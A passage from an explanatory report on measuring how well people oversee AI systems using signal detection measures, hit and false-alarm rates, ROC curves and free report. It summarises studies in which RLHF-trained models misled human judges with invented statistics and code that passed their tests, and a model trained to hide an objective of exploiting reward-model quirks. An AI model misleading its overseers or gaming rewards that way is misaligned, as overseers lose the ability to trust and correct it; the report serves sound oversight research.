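The nurse has the same d′ and would score 76% in 2AFC in every row, but the strict criterion costs the clinic twice as much as the cheapest one.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine, so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers should be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its outputs correctly and stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much (automation bias). They should also be able to disregard or override an output and stop the system.

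These are conditions for catching errors, but the article sets no hit rate that overseers must reach, no limit on false alarms and no method for measuring either. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect compliance testing to fall somewhere between checklists and experiments. A checklist might cover whether overseers have been trained, told about automation bias and given a stop button, but a nurse could satisfy every item and still miss 74% of the bad replies.

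In an experiment, overseers would monitor a system for a set time while testers recorded which errors the overseers detected and whether they overrode the right outputs. An experiment is more informative but expensive. Langer and colleagues note that it takes expertise in user studies, that results from one workplace may not hold in another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat the test after a system update or a change of staff. A precise estimate also requires many replies, which adds to the expense. With 50 bad and 50 good replies, the 95% confidence interval around a measured d′ of 1 still runs from about 0.5 to 1.5.

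The most demanding standard of oversight that Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe in *Keeping an Eye on AI* requires overseers to intervene on wrong outputs and leave sound ones alone, so that they do not introduce new mistakes. Counting only the errors that people catch would also be too little to show whether they meet this standard.

### Wrong answers that people approved

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2025) used accept-or-reject judgments to test whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. It compared outputs from before and after RLHF on two tasks.

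For question answering, Wen and colleagues used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Each of 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to read a passage, a question, two possible answers and the model's argument for one of them, and decide whether the model was right. Exactly one answer was correct, so these judges had some of the information that a forced choice provides. The programming task was closer to a pure yes/no test. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge whether a Python program solved a problem from APPS, a collection of coding problems, and they could write and run their own tests. The researchers had hired 45 freelancers and 20 students but dropped those who did badly in training, including some who blindly agreed with the model, so the remaining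 judges were probably more skeptical than the original pool.

The researchers sampled 250 questions per task. No judge saw the same question twice or knew which version of the model had produced an output. For question answering, they ran RLHF with two different reward models, which stand in for human raters during training. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other on general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest of a problem's official tests.

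After RLHF, people approved a much larger share of the wrong outputs, although the models had hardly become more accurate. The share rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points on APPS. The paper calls this share the "false positive rate", but in this report it is the miss rate, because a wrong output is a target and approving it is a miss. Judges spent at least as much time after RLHF, still using their full three minutes on QuALITY and averaging 558 seconds on the programs, up from 540.

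The judges' comments suggest why they missed the errors. The question-answering model invented statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the judges' own tests. One of its programs passed every test a judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but the judge found its fault because the code was laid out more clearly.

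More misses could mean that people had become less able to recognize errors or more willing to approve. To tell these apart, one needs the false-alarm rate, which here is the share of correct outputs that people rejected. It can be estimated from the overall error rate, since

error rate = share wrong × miss rate + share correct × false-alarm rate.

About half of the question-answering outputs and 35% of the programs were correct. With the general reward model, for example, the error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2% and the miss rate from 46.7% to 70.2%. These figures imply that the false-alarm rate fell from about 35% to 26%. The table shows the same calculation for all three settings.

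| Setting | Miss rate | Estimated false-alarm rate | d′ | Criterion *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 45% → 52% | 0.36 → −0.44 | −0.05 → 0.17 |
| QuALITY, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 35% → 26% | 0.47 → 0.11 | 0.15 → 0.58 |
| APPS | 29.6% → 47.9% | 34% → 42% | 0.94 → 0.26 | −0.07 → 0.08 |

Sensitivity fell and the criterion moved toward approval in all three settings. The criterion shift was largest with the general reward model. With the task-specific reward model, judges approved wrong answers more often than right ones. These estimates are rough because the miss rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, while the error rates cover every question. Estimating false alarms from the overall rise in approvals instead gives a final d′ of about 0.65 for programming, but sensitivity still falls in every row.

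*c* can rise even if the judges haven't changed. If RLHF makes both right and wrong outputs more persuasive, both bell curves shift toward less suspicion. A judge who keeps the same cut-off will then flag fewer outputs of both kinds, and *c* will rise because the midpoint between the curves has moved. We therefore can't tell from yes/no data alone whether the model became more persuasive or the judge became more trusting.

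### The dispute over the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the models became misleading because of bugs in their training. The training code cut each QuALITY passage to its first 482 tokens before showing it to the model. When the critics used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, it classified about 88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passage at all. Under these conditions, a model can learn to sound correct but has little opportunity to learn to answer correctly. In the programming task, the training code also cut off the end of about a third of the problem descriptions.

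The critics repeated the training for only one of the three settings, QuALITY with the general reward model, and did not repeat the human judgments. They supplied full passages, used a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. Unlike the original model, however, this one did not become less accurate as its reward rose, so the original result depended on more than the missing text.

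In their reply, Wen and colleagues say that they deliberately used flawed reward models to imitate weak supervision. They did not prompt the models to deceive people or explicitly reward deception. They add that popular training software often truncates text, and that human raters with little time cannot check a long passage either.

The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, at least for question answering. It does not undermine the evidence that people approve many wrong answers when given persuasive arguments for them. But drops in sensitivity this large may not occur with models trained on complete inputs.

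### What to do with "not sure"

The judges in these experiments gave one of five levels of confidence, and Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as approval. "Not sure" therefore counted as a rejection, which raised judges' scores on wrong outputs and lowered them on correct ones. This cutoff also affects comparisons between models. When the researchers trained a model directly on correct answers, its unconvincing explanations led many judges to say they were unsure, and those judges got credit for catching an error whenever the answer was wrong.

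Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) published enough detail in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* to show how much this choice matters. They put 786 people into three-member groups for ten-minute text discussions, without telling them that some teammates were AI agents. Participants then labeled each teammate "human", "AI" or "not sure". Of 685 judgments about AI teammates, 217 were "AI", 358 "human" and 110 "not sure". Of 887 judgments about human teammates, 245 were "AI", 495 "human" and 147 "not sure".

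| Treatment of "not sure" | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as "human" | 32% | 28% | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Left out | 38% | 33% | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Counts as "AI" | 48% | 44% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Counts as an error either way | 32% | 44% | −0.33 | 0.31 |

The first row matches the rates that Yan and colleagues report, although they write in their methods section that they did not force unsure answers into either category. In the first three rows, d′ barely changes while the hit rate ranges from 32% to 48%. In the last row, people seem to do worse than chance only because the scoring penalizes unsure answers.

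The *c* of 0.54 shows a considerable lean toward answering "human". The paper calls this a "slight tendency" based on β, the ratio of the two curves' heights at the criterion, but when d′ is near zero the curves almost coincide, so β is close to 1 wherever the criterion lies.

Leaving out unsure answers had little effect here because participants were about equally unsure about people and machines and could barely tell them apart. With more capable judges, it inflates the score by removing the hardest replies from the test. Suppose the nurse with a d′ of 1 answers "not sure" whenever suspicion lies between 0 and 1. The nurse confidently flags 50% of bad replies and passes 16%, and flags 16% of good replies and passes 50%. Without the unsure answers, the hit rate is 76% and the false-alarm rate is 24%, which raises the measured d′ to 1.41.

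A sensible rule for a test of oversight is to score "not sure" by what would happen to the reply at work. If the clinic holds doubtful replies, "not sure" counts as a flag, and if the clinic sends them, "not sure" counts as a pass. If doubtful replies go to a pharmacist, the tester needs to count them separately and also test the pharmacist. Peh and colleagues go further for outputs that break no written rule, counting it as a false alarm to refuse or cancel the work and as the right answer to raise the matter with the person responsible.

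### Accepting and rejecting AI advice

People who receive AI advice also make an accept-or-reject decision. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on tasks including diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. When people's own judgment conflicted with the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time if the AI was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong. In four of the datasets, different people had judged the cases with and without advice, so the researchers inferred how often people switched by comparing the two groups.

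Berger and colleagues count accepting correct advice as a hit. If we instead count rejecting wrong advice as a hit and rejecting correct advice as a false alarm, the hit rate was 80% and the false-alarm rate was 66%. Then d′ = 0.84 − 0.41 = 0.43 and *c* = −0.63. People rejected most of the wrong advice largely because they rejected most advice that contradicted them.

These rates leave out every case where the person and the AI initially agreed. The AI was wrong in 23% of all cases, and in about 10% of all cases the person had independently made the same mistake. If people kept their answer whenever the AI agreed with them, as the paper's model assumes, they rejected only about 45% of all wrong advice and 18% of all correct advice. Including these cases gives a *c* of 0.52, which suggests that people were reluctant to reject advice rather than quick to reject it, as the original rates implied.

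The paper compares this arrangement with one in which the person answers without seeing the AI's answer, and a second person, also unaided, breaks any tie. The second arrangement was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average, though it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Berger and colleagues explain the gap by saying that people are poor at telling good advice from bad and use too little of it.

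The pooled rates mainly support the second reason. Tiebreakers sided with a correct AI 71% of the time and against a wrong one 47% of the time. Their d′ was therefore 0.48, barely above the 0.43 of people who received advice, but their *c* was 0.31 instead of −0.63. Since the AI was right in about six of every ten conflicts, siding with it more often raised accuracy in those cases from about 52% to 62%. By the √2 relation, forced-choice scores would have been 62% for people who received advice and 63% for tiebreakers, which would have hidden the difference in *c*. These rates pool ten datasets, so the individual tasks may not all follow this pattern.

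### Why one rate is not enough

The main weakness of yes/no tests is that researchers often reduce the results to one number. A hit rate of 80% means little without the false-alarm rate of 66%. Similarly, GPT-4 was judged human 54% of the time in the two-party Turing test, which is hard to interpret without the 67% for real people. Even percent correct mixes people's ability to detect misbehavior with their willingness to flag it. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that two forms of AI assistance can produce similar performance while leading people to make different errors. An AI that recommends an answer changes how much evidence people demand, while one that helps them examine hypotheses leaves that amount about the same as without AI.

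*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models acting as overseers, notes that a change in sensitivity calls for a different response than a change in criterion. A clinic can tell an overly suspicious nurse to hold fewer replies, but that instruction will not help a nurse who cannot distinguish bad replies from good ones.

The usual reply is to include clean items and report both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The clean items should be difficult enough to tempt a suspicious reviewer, and Peh and colleagues recommend using true statements that sound surprising. A workplace can use the two rates to calculate the expected cost of its own mistakes. But a single pair of rates can mislead. In Brady and colleagues' example, Tim has the better memory but the lower d′, which is calculated from those rates.

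## The case for rating scales

A researcher could have avoided misjudging Tim by asking how sure he was of each answer. The researcher could then have calculated how many hits and false alarms Tim would have had with stricter criteria, including one close to John's.

The strongest argument for rating scales is that they let a researcher separate a reviewer's ability from their caution without assuming the shape of the ROC curve. A six-level scale yields five pairs of hit and false-alarm rates from one session. Repeated yes/no tests could also produce several pairs, but each repetition takes more of the reviewer's time and needs fresh outputs.

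A reviewer can first decide whether to accept or reject, and then rate how sure they are. With three levels of confidence, this gives a six-level scale from "certainly bad" to "certainly fine", and the cutoff in the middle is the reviewer's decision.

### Building a curve from ratings

Suppose a programmer reviews 200 code changes made by an AI agent, of which 100 contain a planted flaw.

| Rating | Meaning | Flawed changes | Clean changes |
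|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Reject, certain | 36 | 2 |
| 5 | Reject, fairly sure | 15 | 5 |
| 4 | Reject, unsure | 12 | 9 |
| 3 | Accept, unsure | 12 | 15 |
| 2 | Accept, fairly sure | 13 | 29 |
| 1 | Accept, certain | 12 | 40 |

Lowering the cutoff one level at a time gives five points on the ROC curve.

| Ratings counted as a flag | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36% | 2% | 1.70 |
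| 5 and 6 | 51% | 7% | 1.50 |
| 4 to 6 (the actual decision) | 63% | 16% | 1.33 |
| 3 to 6 | 75% | 31% | 1.17 |
| 2 to 6 | 88% | 60% | 0.92 |

Straight lines join these five points to each other and to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). The region under each line is a trapezoid, whose area is the rise in the false-alarm rate times the average of the hit rates at the line's two ends. The first area is 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.004, and the second is 0.05 × 0.435 = 0.022. The other four are 0.051, 0.104, 0.236 and 0.376. All six add up to an AUC of 0.79.

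Since the AUC equals 2AFC accuracy, the tester could get the same number by pairing every flawed change with every clean one and finding the fraction of pairs in which the flawed one has the higher rating, counting ties as half. Only the order of the ratings matters, so a scale from 0 to 5 would give the same area.

### Why the curve is lopsided

The programmer's d′ falls from 1.70 at the top of the table to 0.92 at the bottom because the two bell curves have unequal widths. Between the first and last points, z(hit rate) rises by 1.53 and z(false-alarm rate) by 2.31, a slope of 0.66. The target curve is therefore about 1/0.66 = 1.5 times as wide as the clean one.

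An ROC curve of such data rises steeply on the left, where even a programmer who flags only when very sure catches the glaring flaws. It flattens toward the right, where the programmer catches the subtle flaws only by flagging nearly everything.

*Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time* (Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau, 2026) reports the same lopsidedness in 11 datasets from 1,152 people, who said whether a faint pattern or letter was present and then rated their confidence. The target curve was on average 1.52 times as wide as the other. One likely reason is that stronger signals in the nervous system also vary more. Two of the datasets with the widest target curves mixed trials of different difficulty, as a test of AI oversight does when it includes both obvious and subtle flaws.

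Unequal widths can hide real ability. In one of Miyoshi and colleagues' examples, the target curve is 1.5 times as wide as the clean curve and is centered only 0.5 above it. A lenient judge with a criterion of −1 flags 84% of both the targets and the clean items, which gives a d′ of zero. With a criterion of 1, the same judge would have a d′ of 0.67.

The measure d_a corrects for this by dividing the distance between the centers by a kind of average of the two widths. If the clean curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the target curve has a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, then

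d_a = μ / √[(1 + σ²)/2].

When σ is 1, d_a equals d′. For the programmer, the line through the z-transformed points crosses z(false-alarm rate) = 0 at a z(hit rate) of about 1.0. This value equals μ/σ, so μ is about 1.5 and d_a is 1.5/√1.625 = 1.18.

This average is chosen because it lets d_a replace d′ in the earlier 2AFC formula. In a 2AFC trial, the difference between the two levels of suspicion has a mean of μ and a variance of 1 + σ², so the judge is right with probability Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)), which equals Φ(d_a/√2). For the programmer, this gives 80%, slightly more than the area of 0.79, because straight lines leave out a little of the area under the curve.

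Across the 11 datasets, d′ averaged 1.85 and d_a averaged 1.43. The gap was larger for people with stricter criteria, so d′ would make a cautious reviewer look better than an equally able reviewer who flags problems more readily. Unequal widths may not explain the whole gap. Miyoshi and colleagues note that people's confidence is often less closely related to their accuracy than the theory predicts, which also lowers d_a. A programmer who makes good decisions but chooses carelessly between "certain" and "unsure" would score lower on d_a than on a forced-choice test.

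Response times can replace confidence ratings, with fast answers treated as confident ones. In the visual tasks, response times gave an average d_a of 1.36 and ranked people much as the ratings did, but in memory tasks they underestimated ability. They would probably underestimate it in code review too, where a slow answer may mean that the programmer ran a test and is now certain.

### Rating statements and faces

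A measure that does not depend on the criterion would be useful in research on AI-generated material. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a review of 40 studies, found the results hard to compare because the studies measured performance in different ways. Two recent experiments collected ratings and reported AUCs.

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged whether written accounts of surgery, car accidents and missed deadlines were true. Each person rated ten accounts on a slider from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true). A second slider above it showed the verdict of an AI lie detector. The detector was fictitious, and the experimenters set its accuracy at 89% for some participants and 54% for others.

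| Stated accuracy of the AI | AUC of people with AI advice | AUC of the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 54% | 0.57 | 0.54 |

People with the accurate AI did much worse than they would have done by copying its slider. They were especially reluctant to accept accusations of lying. When either AI rated an account as a lie, people moved its rating an average of 19 points toward "true" on a 100-point scale, but when it rated an account as true, they moved it only 5 points toward "lie". To lower the AUC, people must also have rated some lies as more truthful than some true accounts that the AI had ranked above them, because leniency that added the same number of points to every rating would leave their order unchanged.

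Some of this reordering may come from differences in how people used the slider. The reported statistics imply that Loconte and colleagues pooled everyone's ratings into one curve per condition. Suppose one reviewer gives every clean output a 2 and every bad one a 4, while a second gives every clean output a 4 and every bad one a 6. Each has an AUC of 1. If they review equal numbers of outputs, their pooled AUC is 0.875, because the first reviewer's bad outputs tie with the second's clean ones. The study also had no group without AI advice, so it doesn't show whether the accurate AI helped people.

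Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, avoided the pooling problem by computing an AUC for each person. They asked 2,203 students to rate 200 faces, half of them AI-made, from 1 (fake) to 10 (real). The average AUC was 0.53, which is close to chance but, with so many participants, reliably above 0.5. It corresponds to a d_a of about 0.11. A neural network classified 97% of the images correctly, so they contained far more evidence than people used.

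When the scale was also split into "fake" and "real", people identified 31% of the fake faces and wrongly called 33% of the real ones fake, a d′ slightly below zero. The full range of ratings showed a small amount of discrimination that this single cutoff missed.

In a second experiment, 1,901 students rated 70 ten-second videos, half of them deepfakes. The scale differed from the first experiment's and ran from "100% fake" through 50% to "100% real". The average AUC was 0.67, and students recognized half of the deepfakes and 75% of the real videos. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues warn that the two scales may have prompted different judgments, one about the viewer's certainty and the other about how artificial the material looked. They suggest asking for a binary answer first and then a separate confidence rating.

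### Mean ratings move with the criterion

Researchers who collect ratings often skip the ROC curve and compare averages, for example by using the gap between mean reliability ratings to measure how well people tell true headlines from fake ones. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, showed that this gap can more than double without any change in ability.

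In one model, a person rates headlines from 1 to 7, and the bell curves for true and fake headlines are one standard deviation apart. When the six cutoffs between ratings were spread widely, the mean ratings of true and fake headlines differed by 1.00. Moving the cutoffs so that the person gave lower ratings throughout raised the difference to 1.18. Bunching them around the point where the curves cross, so that most ratings were 1s and 7s, raised it to 2.18. The AUC varied by only 0.019 across the three versions.

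This follows from how mean ratings are calculated. An item starts at 1 and gains a point for every cutoff it exceeds, so a group's mean rating is 1 plus the sum of the shares of its items above each cutoff. The difference between two groups' means is therefore the sum of the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate at each cutoff. In the programmer's table this is 0.34 + 0.44 + 0.47 + 0.44 + 0.28 = 1.97. Each term is a corrected hit rate, one of the six measures that ranked Tim and John in the wrong order, and it is largest where the curves cross. People who place their cutoffs close together near that point get a large difference whatever their ability.

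This matters for studies of training. Bad News is an online game meant to protect players against misinformation. In one experiment, players rated seven fake posts and two true ones before and after the game. Their ratings of both kinds fell, but ratings of fake posts fell more, and the original researchers concluded that players had become better at telling them apart. When Higham and colleagues reanalyzed the data from 1,216 players, the average AUC was 0.82 before the game and 0.83 after it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The players' criterion had shifted, so they demanded more evidence before believing any post. Each player's AUC is imprecise because it relies on only two true posts, but the average over 1,216 players is precise enough to rule out all but a very small improvement.

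A course for people who check AI outputs could produce the same illusion. If it makes them rate everything as more suspicious, the gap between their mean ratings for bad and clean outputs may grow even though they rank the outputs exactly as before.

### Certainty and severity on one scale

An ROC curve requires a scale that measures how strongly the judge suspects misbehavior. Many scales in AI safety also measure something else, such as how serious the misbehavior is. A nurse who rates a chatbot's reply 3 out of 5 for harm may be certain of a small error, such as a missing reminder to take ibuprofen with food, or half convinced of a dangerous one. If the tester counts only 4s and 5s as flags, the tester will record the small error as a miss even though the nurse was certain of it.

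*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions (2025)*, a paper from OpenAI, has human reviewers rate responses as unsafe (0), borderline unsafe (1), borderline safe (2) or safe (3), and reports the averages. "Borderline" could mean that a violation is mild or that the reviewer is unsure. An average of 1.5 could come from a model whose responses are all borderline or from one whose responses are unsafe half the time and safe the other half, and the two models need very different precautions.

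Early red-teaming research, in which people try to provoke harmful outputs, had a related problem with disagreement between raters. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms (2022)*, the attacker and three reviewers rated on a five-point scale how successfully the attack had made the model say something bad. Their agreement was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no, agreement rose to 0.49. Some of the rise occurs because Fleiss's kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as serious a disagreement as a 1 against a 5. But the rise also suggests that the raters agreed more about whether an attack had worked than about how well it had worked.

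Severity judgments can also depend on how a prompt is worded instead of how dangerous it is. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences (2026)* reports harm ratings that differed by as much as 100 points between prompts with the same dangerous content but different phrasing.

But a plain yes or no loses information that a defender needs. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades attacks on AI agents at seven levels, according to whether the agent's action was reversible, affected another party or gave the agent more privileges. One defense had an attack-success rate of zero but still let data leak to another party through a tool that it did not filter. Because these grades are based on logged actions, they depend less on a rater's mood or doubts than a general impression of harm does. In human review, the tester can ask how sure the reviewer is that something is wrong and,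 separately, how serious it would be, then build the ROC curve from the confidence ratings.

### When ratings and choices disagree

If a person gives one output a 5 and another a 3, they should prefer the first when they see the two together. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested this in *Peering Through Preferences*. People rated a small language model's responses on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers separately collected choices between pairs of the same responses, with "equal" as an option. Across 500 comparisons, the ratings and the choices disagreed 59% of the time. GPT-3.5 was about as inconsistent when it judged 42,000 comparisons.

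The ratings favored one response and the choice favored the other in only 14% of the human comparisons. In another 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Ties are common when two decent responses can both get a 6. People who use the same format also disagree about ties. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges (2026)*, five people compared 120 pairs of answers, and 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice.

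Ordinary inconsistency between people may account for most of the 59% disagreement between ratings and choices. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority choice of three others, giving half credit when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring their comparison of ratings and choices the same way gives 40.6% + ½ × 45% = 63.1%. By this measure, ratings and choices disagreed no more than different people's choices did.

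The format still affected some conclusions. Bansal and colleagues used GPT-3.5's feedback to train two scoring models, one on ratings and one on choices, and had each pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged the results in pairs, the model trained on choices improved the win rate over the untrained baseline by 11.2 percentage points, and the model trained on ratings improved it by 5.3. When people rated the results instead, the gains were nearly equal, at 4.3 points for the model trained on choices and 5 for the model trained on ratings.

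Pairwise comparisons can be more consistent than ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts both rated and compared Chinese paintings, with five experts judging each of three categories. Agreement between the experts' rankings, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.795 from comparisons and 0.697 from ratings. Comparisons still had the advantage when both formats used the same number of judgments. But comparisons only produce a ranking, and the researchers needed ratings to place the paintings on a common scale from 1 to 5. This is a serious gap for oversight because the best of ten code changes may still contain a security hole.

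Comparisons may also magnify the influence of features unrelated to quality. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this on AI judges, not people. In each pair of responses, they rewrote the one the judge had ranked lower to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering, then asked the judge again. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared the two responses directly and in 9% when it scored each separately.

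The scores were this stable partly because they were coarse. On other pairs, which the experimenters matched for quality, the judges gave both responses the same score 85% to 93% of the time but declared a tie in at most 7% of direct comparisons. Ties were correct for these pairs, but a judge that gives most responses the same score may also miss a real flaw.

We don't know whether ratings would protect human reviewers in the same way. People do respond to assertiveness when they compare answers. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma et al., 2026) showed people pairs of deceptive AI answers and asked which they would be more likely to follow. In 78% of comparisons, they chose the answer that the AI had reported it could defend more firmly. People did not rate the answers one at a time, so the preference might be just as strong without a comparison.

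## The case for free report

In ratings, yes/no judgments and forced choices, somebody has already picked out the item to judge. People who oversee AI systems often have to find it themselves. A scientist who receives a paper from an AI research agent doesn't know whether it contains a mistake, where the mistake might be, or what kind it might be, such as a wrong number, a missing caveat or an analysis that the agent never ran. Free report is the only one of the four formats that leaves all of this open, so it's the only one that tests everything the scientist has to do.

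An overseer has to look in the right place, recognize the problem there and decide to report it. Suppose a reviewer examines 40% of the statements in a long document, recognizes 70% of the errors among them and reports 80% of the errors they recognize. The reviewer catches 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 22% of the errors. A yes/no test that presented the same statements one at a time would remove the search and give a hit rate of 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. An employer needs the 22% figure to estimate how many errors will get through.

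Free report can also uncover misbehavior that the tester did not think of. A nurse asked whether a chatbot's reply contains dangerous drug advice may correctly answer "no" even though the reply reveals another patient's medical history. Naming a type of fault also affects what people look for, and free report lets the tester avoid naming one.

### An hour with a flawed paper

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers under similar conditions in *DiscoveryAgent*. DiscoveryAgent is a group of AI agents that carries out research projects and records every step. It comes with audit agents that search those records and answer a scientist's questions about them. The experiment tested whether the audit agents help people find errors in an AI-written paper about one of the projects, on predicting how mutations affect proteins.

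To create the errors, language models proposed 75 alterations that would misrepresent the research and labeled each easy, medium or hard to find. The researchers discarded the easy ones, the duplicates and those nobody could reasonably find in the time allowed, such as small numerical changes within the error bars. A language model then wrote the remaining 36 into the paper.

Eight people reviewed the paper, randomly assigned to two groups of four. They timed themselves for an hour, looked for errors as they would for a conference, and recorded the location of each problem with an explanation. One group had only the paper and the code, and could search the code by keyword but could not use any AI tools. The other group also had the records of the agents' work and an audit assistant.

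| | Paper and code only | With records and audit assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Findings per reviewer | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 (4.8%) | 14 of 33 (42.4%) |
| Planted errors found per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Share of the 36 planted errors found per reviewer | 0.7% | 9.7% |

The average of 0.25 means that one reviewer without the assistant found one planted error and the other three found none. The paper's abstract reports that people with audit agents found 14 times as many errors, but this ratio depends on that single finding. If a second reviewer in that group had found one error, the ratio would have been seven. Four people per group are far too few to say how large the benefit is.

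The experiment also gave one group of reviewers two things the others lacked, the assistant and access to the agents' logs. Some of the planted errors misrepresented those logs, so a reviewer with only the paper and code might have had no way to confirm them. A group with the logs but no assistant would have shown how much the logs alone helped, and a group with an ordinary AI coding tool would have been closer to how many scientists now work.

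Even the reviewers with the assistant caught only 9.7% of the planted errors. In another experiment in the same paper, nobody had to search for the claims to check. Queen and colleagues gave AI auditors a numbered list of 50 claims from a DiscoveryAgent report, half of them falsified, along with the project's records. The best auditor scored 0.965 on F1, which combines the share of false claims caught with the share of flagged claims that were false and has a maximum of 1. Without the records, the same auditor scored 0.27. The two experiments used different errors and projects, so the format cannot explain the whole gap between the 0.965 and the reviewers' 9.7%. But the high score would be a poor guide to how many errors a person with a similar assistant will find in an hour.

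The reviewers did more than pass on the assistant's suggestions. One used a figure in the paper to dispute a statistical inconsistency the assistant had claimed, and the assistant withdrew the objection. Another asked for an audit of the methods, which found that the code used a different numerical precision from the one stated in the paper. A test that gave reviewers a finished list of suspicious claims would not have measured this part of their work.

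### Suspicions that people keep to themselves

A reviewer who does not report an error may have missed it, or may have suspected it and said nothing. The psychologists Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith studied this difference in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (1996). They asked people general-knowledge questions under two sets of rules. Under forced reporting, participants had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and rate their confidence in each answer. Under free reporting, they could skip questions, but gained money for right answers and lost it for wrong ones.

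When people could skip questions, they mostly gave the answers they were confident about and withheld the rest. They withheld more when the penalty for mistakes was larger. The answers they gave were more often right than when they had to answer every question, but they gave fewer right answers in total because some of the answers they withheld were also right.

Koriat and Goldsmith distinguish the quantity of a person's memory, the share of all questions answered correctly, from its accuracy, the share of given answers that are correct. In the DiscoveryAgent experiment, the equivalent figures for reviewers with only the paper and code were 0.7% for quantity and 4.8% for accuracy. For reviewers with the assistant, they were 9.7% and 42.4%. If the assistant had only made reviewers readier to voice their doubts, quantity would probably have risen while accuracy fell. Both rose, so the assistant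 and the records probably helped reviewers find or recognize errors.

The option to skip questions improves accuracy only if people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Koriat and Goldsmith also tested misleading questions, on which people tended to be confident in wrong answers, and the option helped much less. An overseer faces a similar problem when an AI argues persuasively for a false claim, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

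A conference reviewer has reason to keep quiet about a weak suspicion, since a false accusation wastes the author's time and embarrasses the reviewer. To learn what reviewers noticed but withheld, a tester can ask them to list their minor doubts too, with a confidence rating for each. The tester can also require a verdict on each of the paper's claims afterward, though the questions may prompt new suspicions.

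### Searching a model for a hidden objective

Free report can also test whether people find misbehavior in an AI model itself, where there is even more to search. Marks and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), trained a language model to pursue an objective that it would not reveal. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate an AI's answers during training, by exploiting their known quirks. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong because it had learned that reward models scored such recipes higher.

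Four teams that did not know the objective had three days to investigate the model. Three of them had its training data and its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so they could search the data and examine the model's internal workings as well as talk to it. All three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) concludes that success depended heavily on access to the training data.

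Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, but this does not show that auditors detect hidden objectives 75% of the time. Even if the teams had faced identical conditions, the 95% confidence interval would run from 19% to 99%. But they had different access. All three teams with weights and data succeeded, which gives an interval from 29% to 100%, and the one team without them failed. The game also had only one model and one hidden objective, which may have been unusually easy or hard to find.

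Repeating the game with more people is difficult. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* notes that people cannot play again once they know the answer, that auditors differ in skill and that there are too few experts for a large study. Anthropic therefore built an AI investigator, which can start afresh as often as needed. It solved the same game in 13% of its attempts under realistic conditions, and in 42% when another process combined the findings of many investigators working in parallel. These rates are usable for the AI investigator, but they don't show how often human teams would succeed, because the investigator sometimes lost track of its work during long investigations in ways a person would not.

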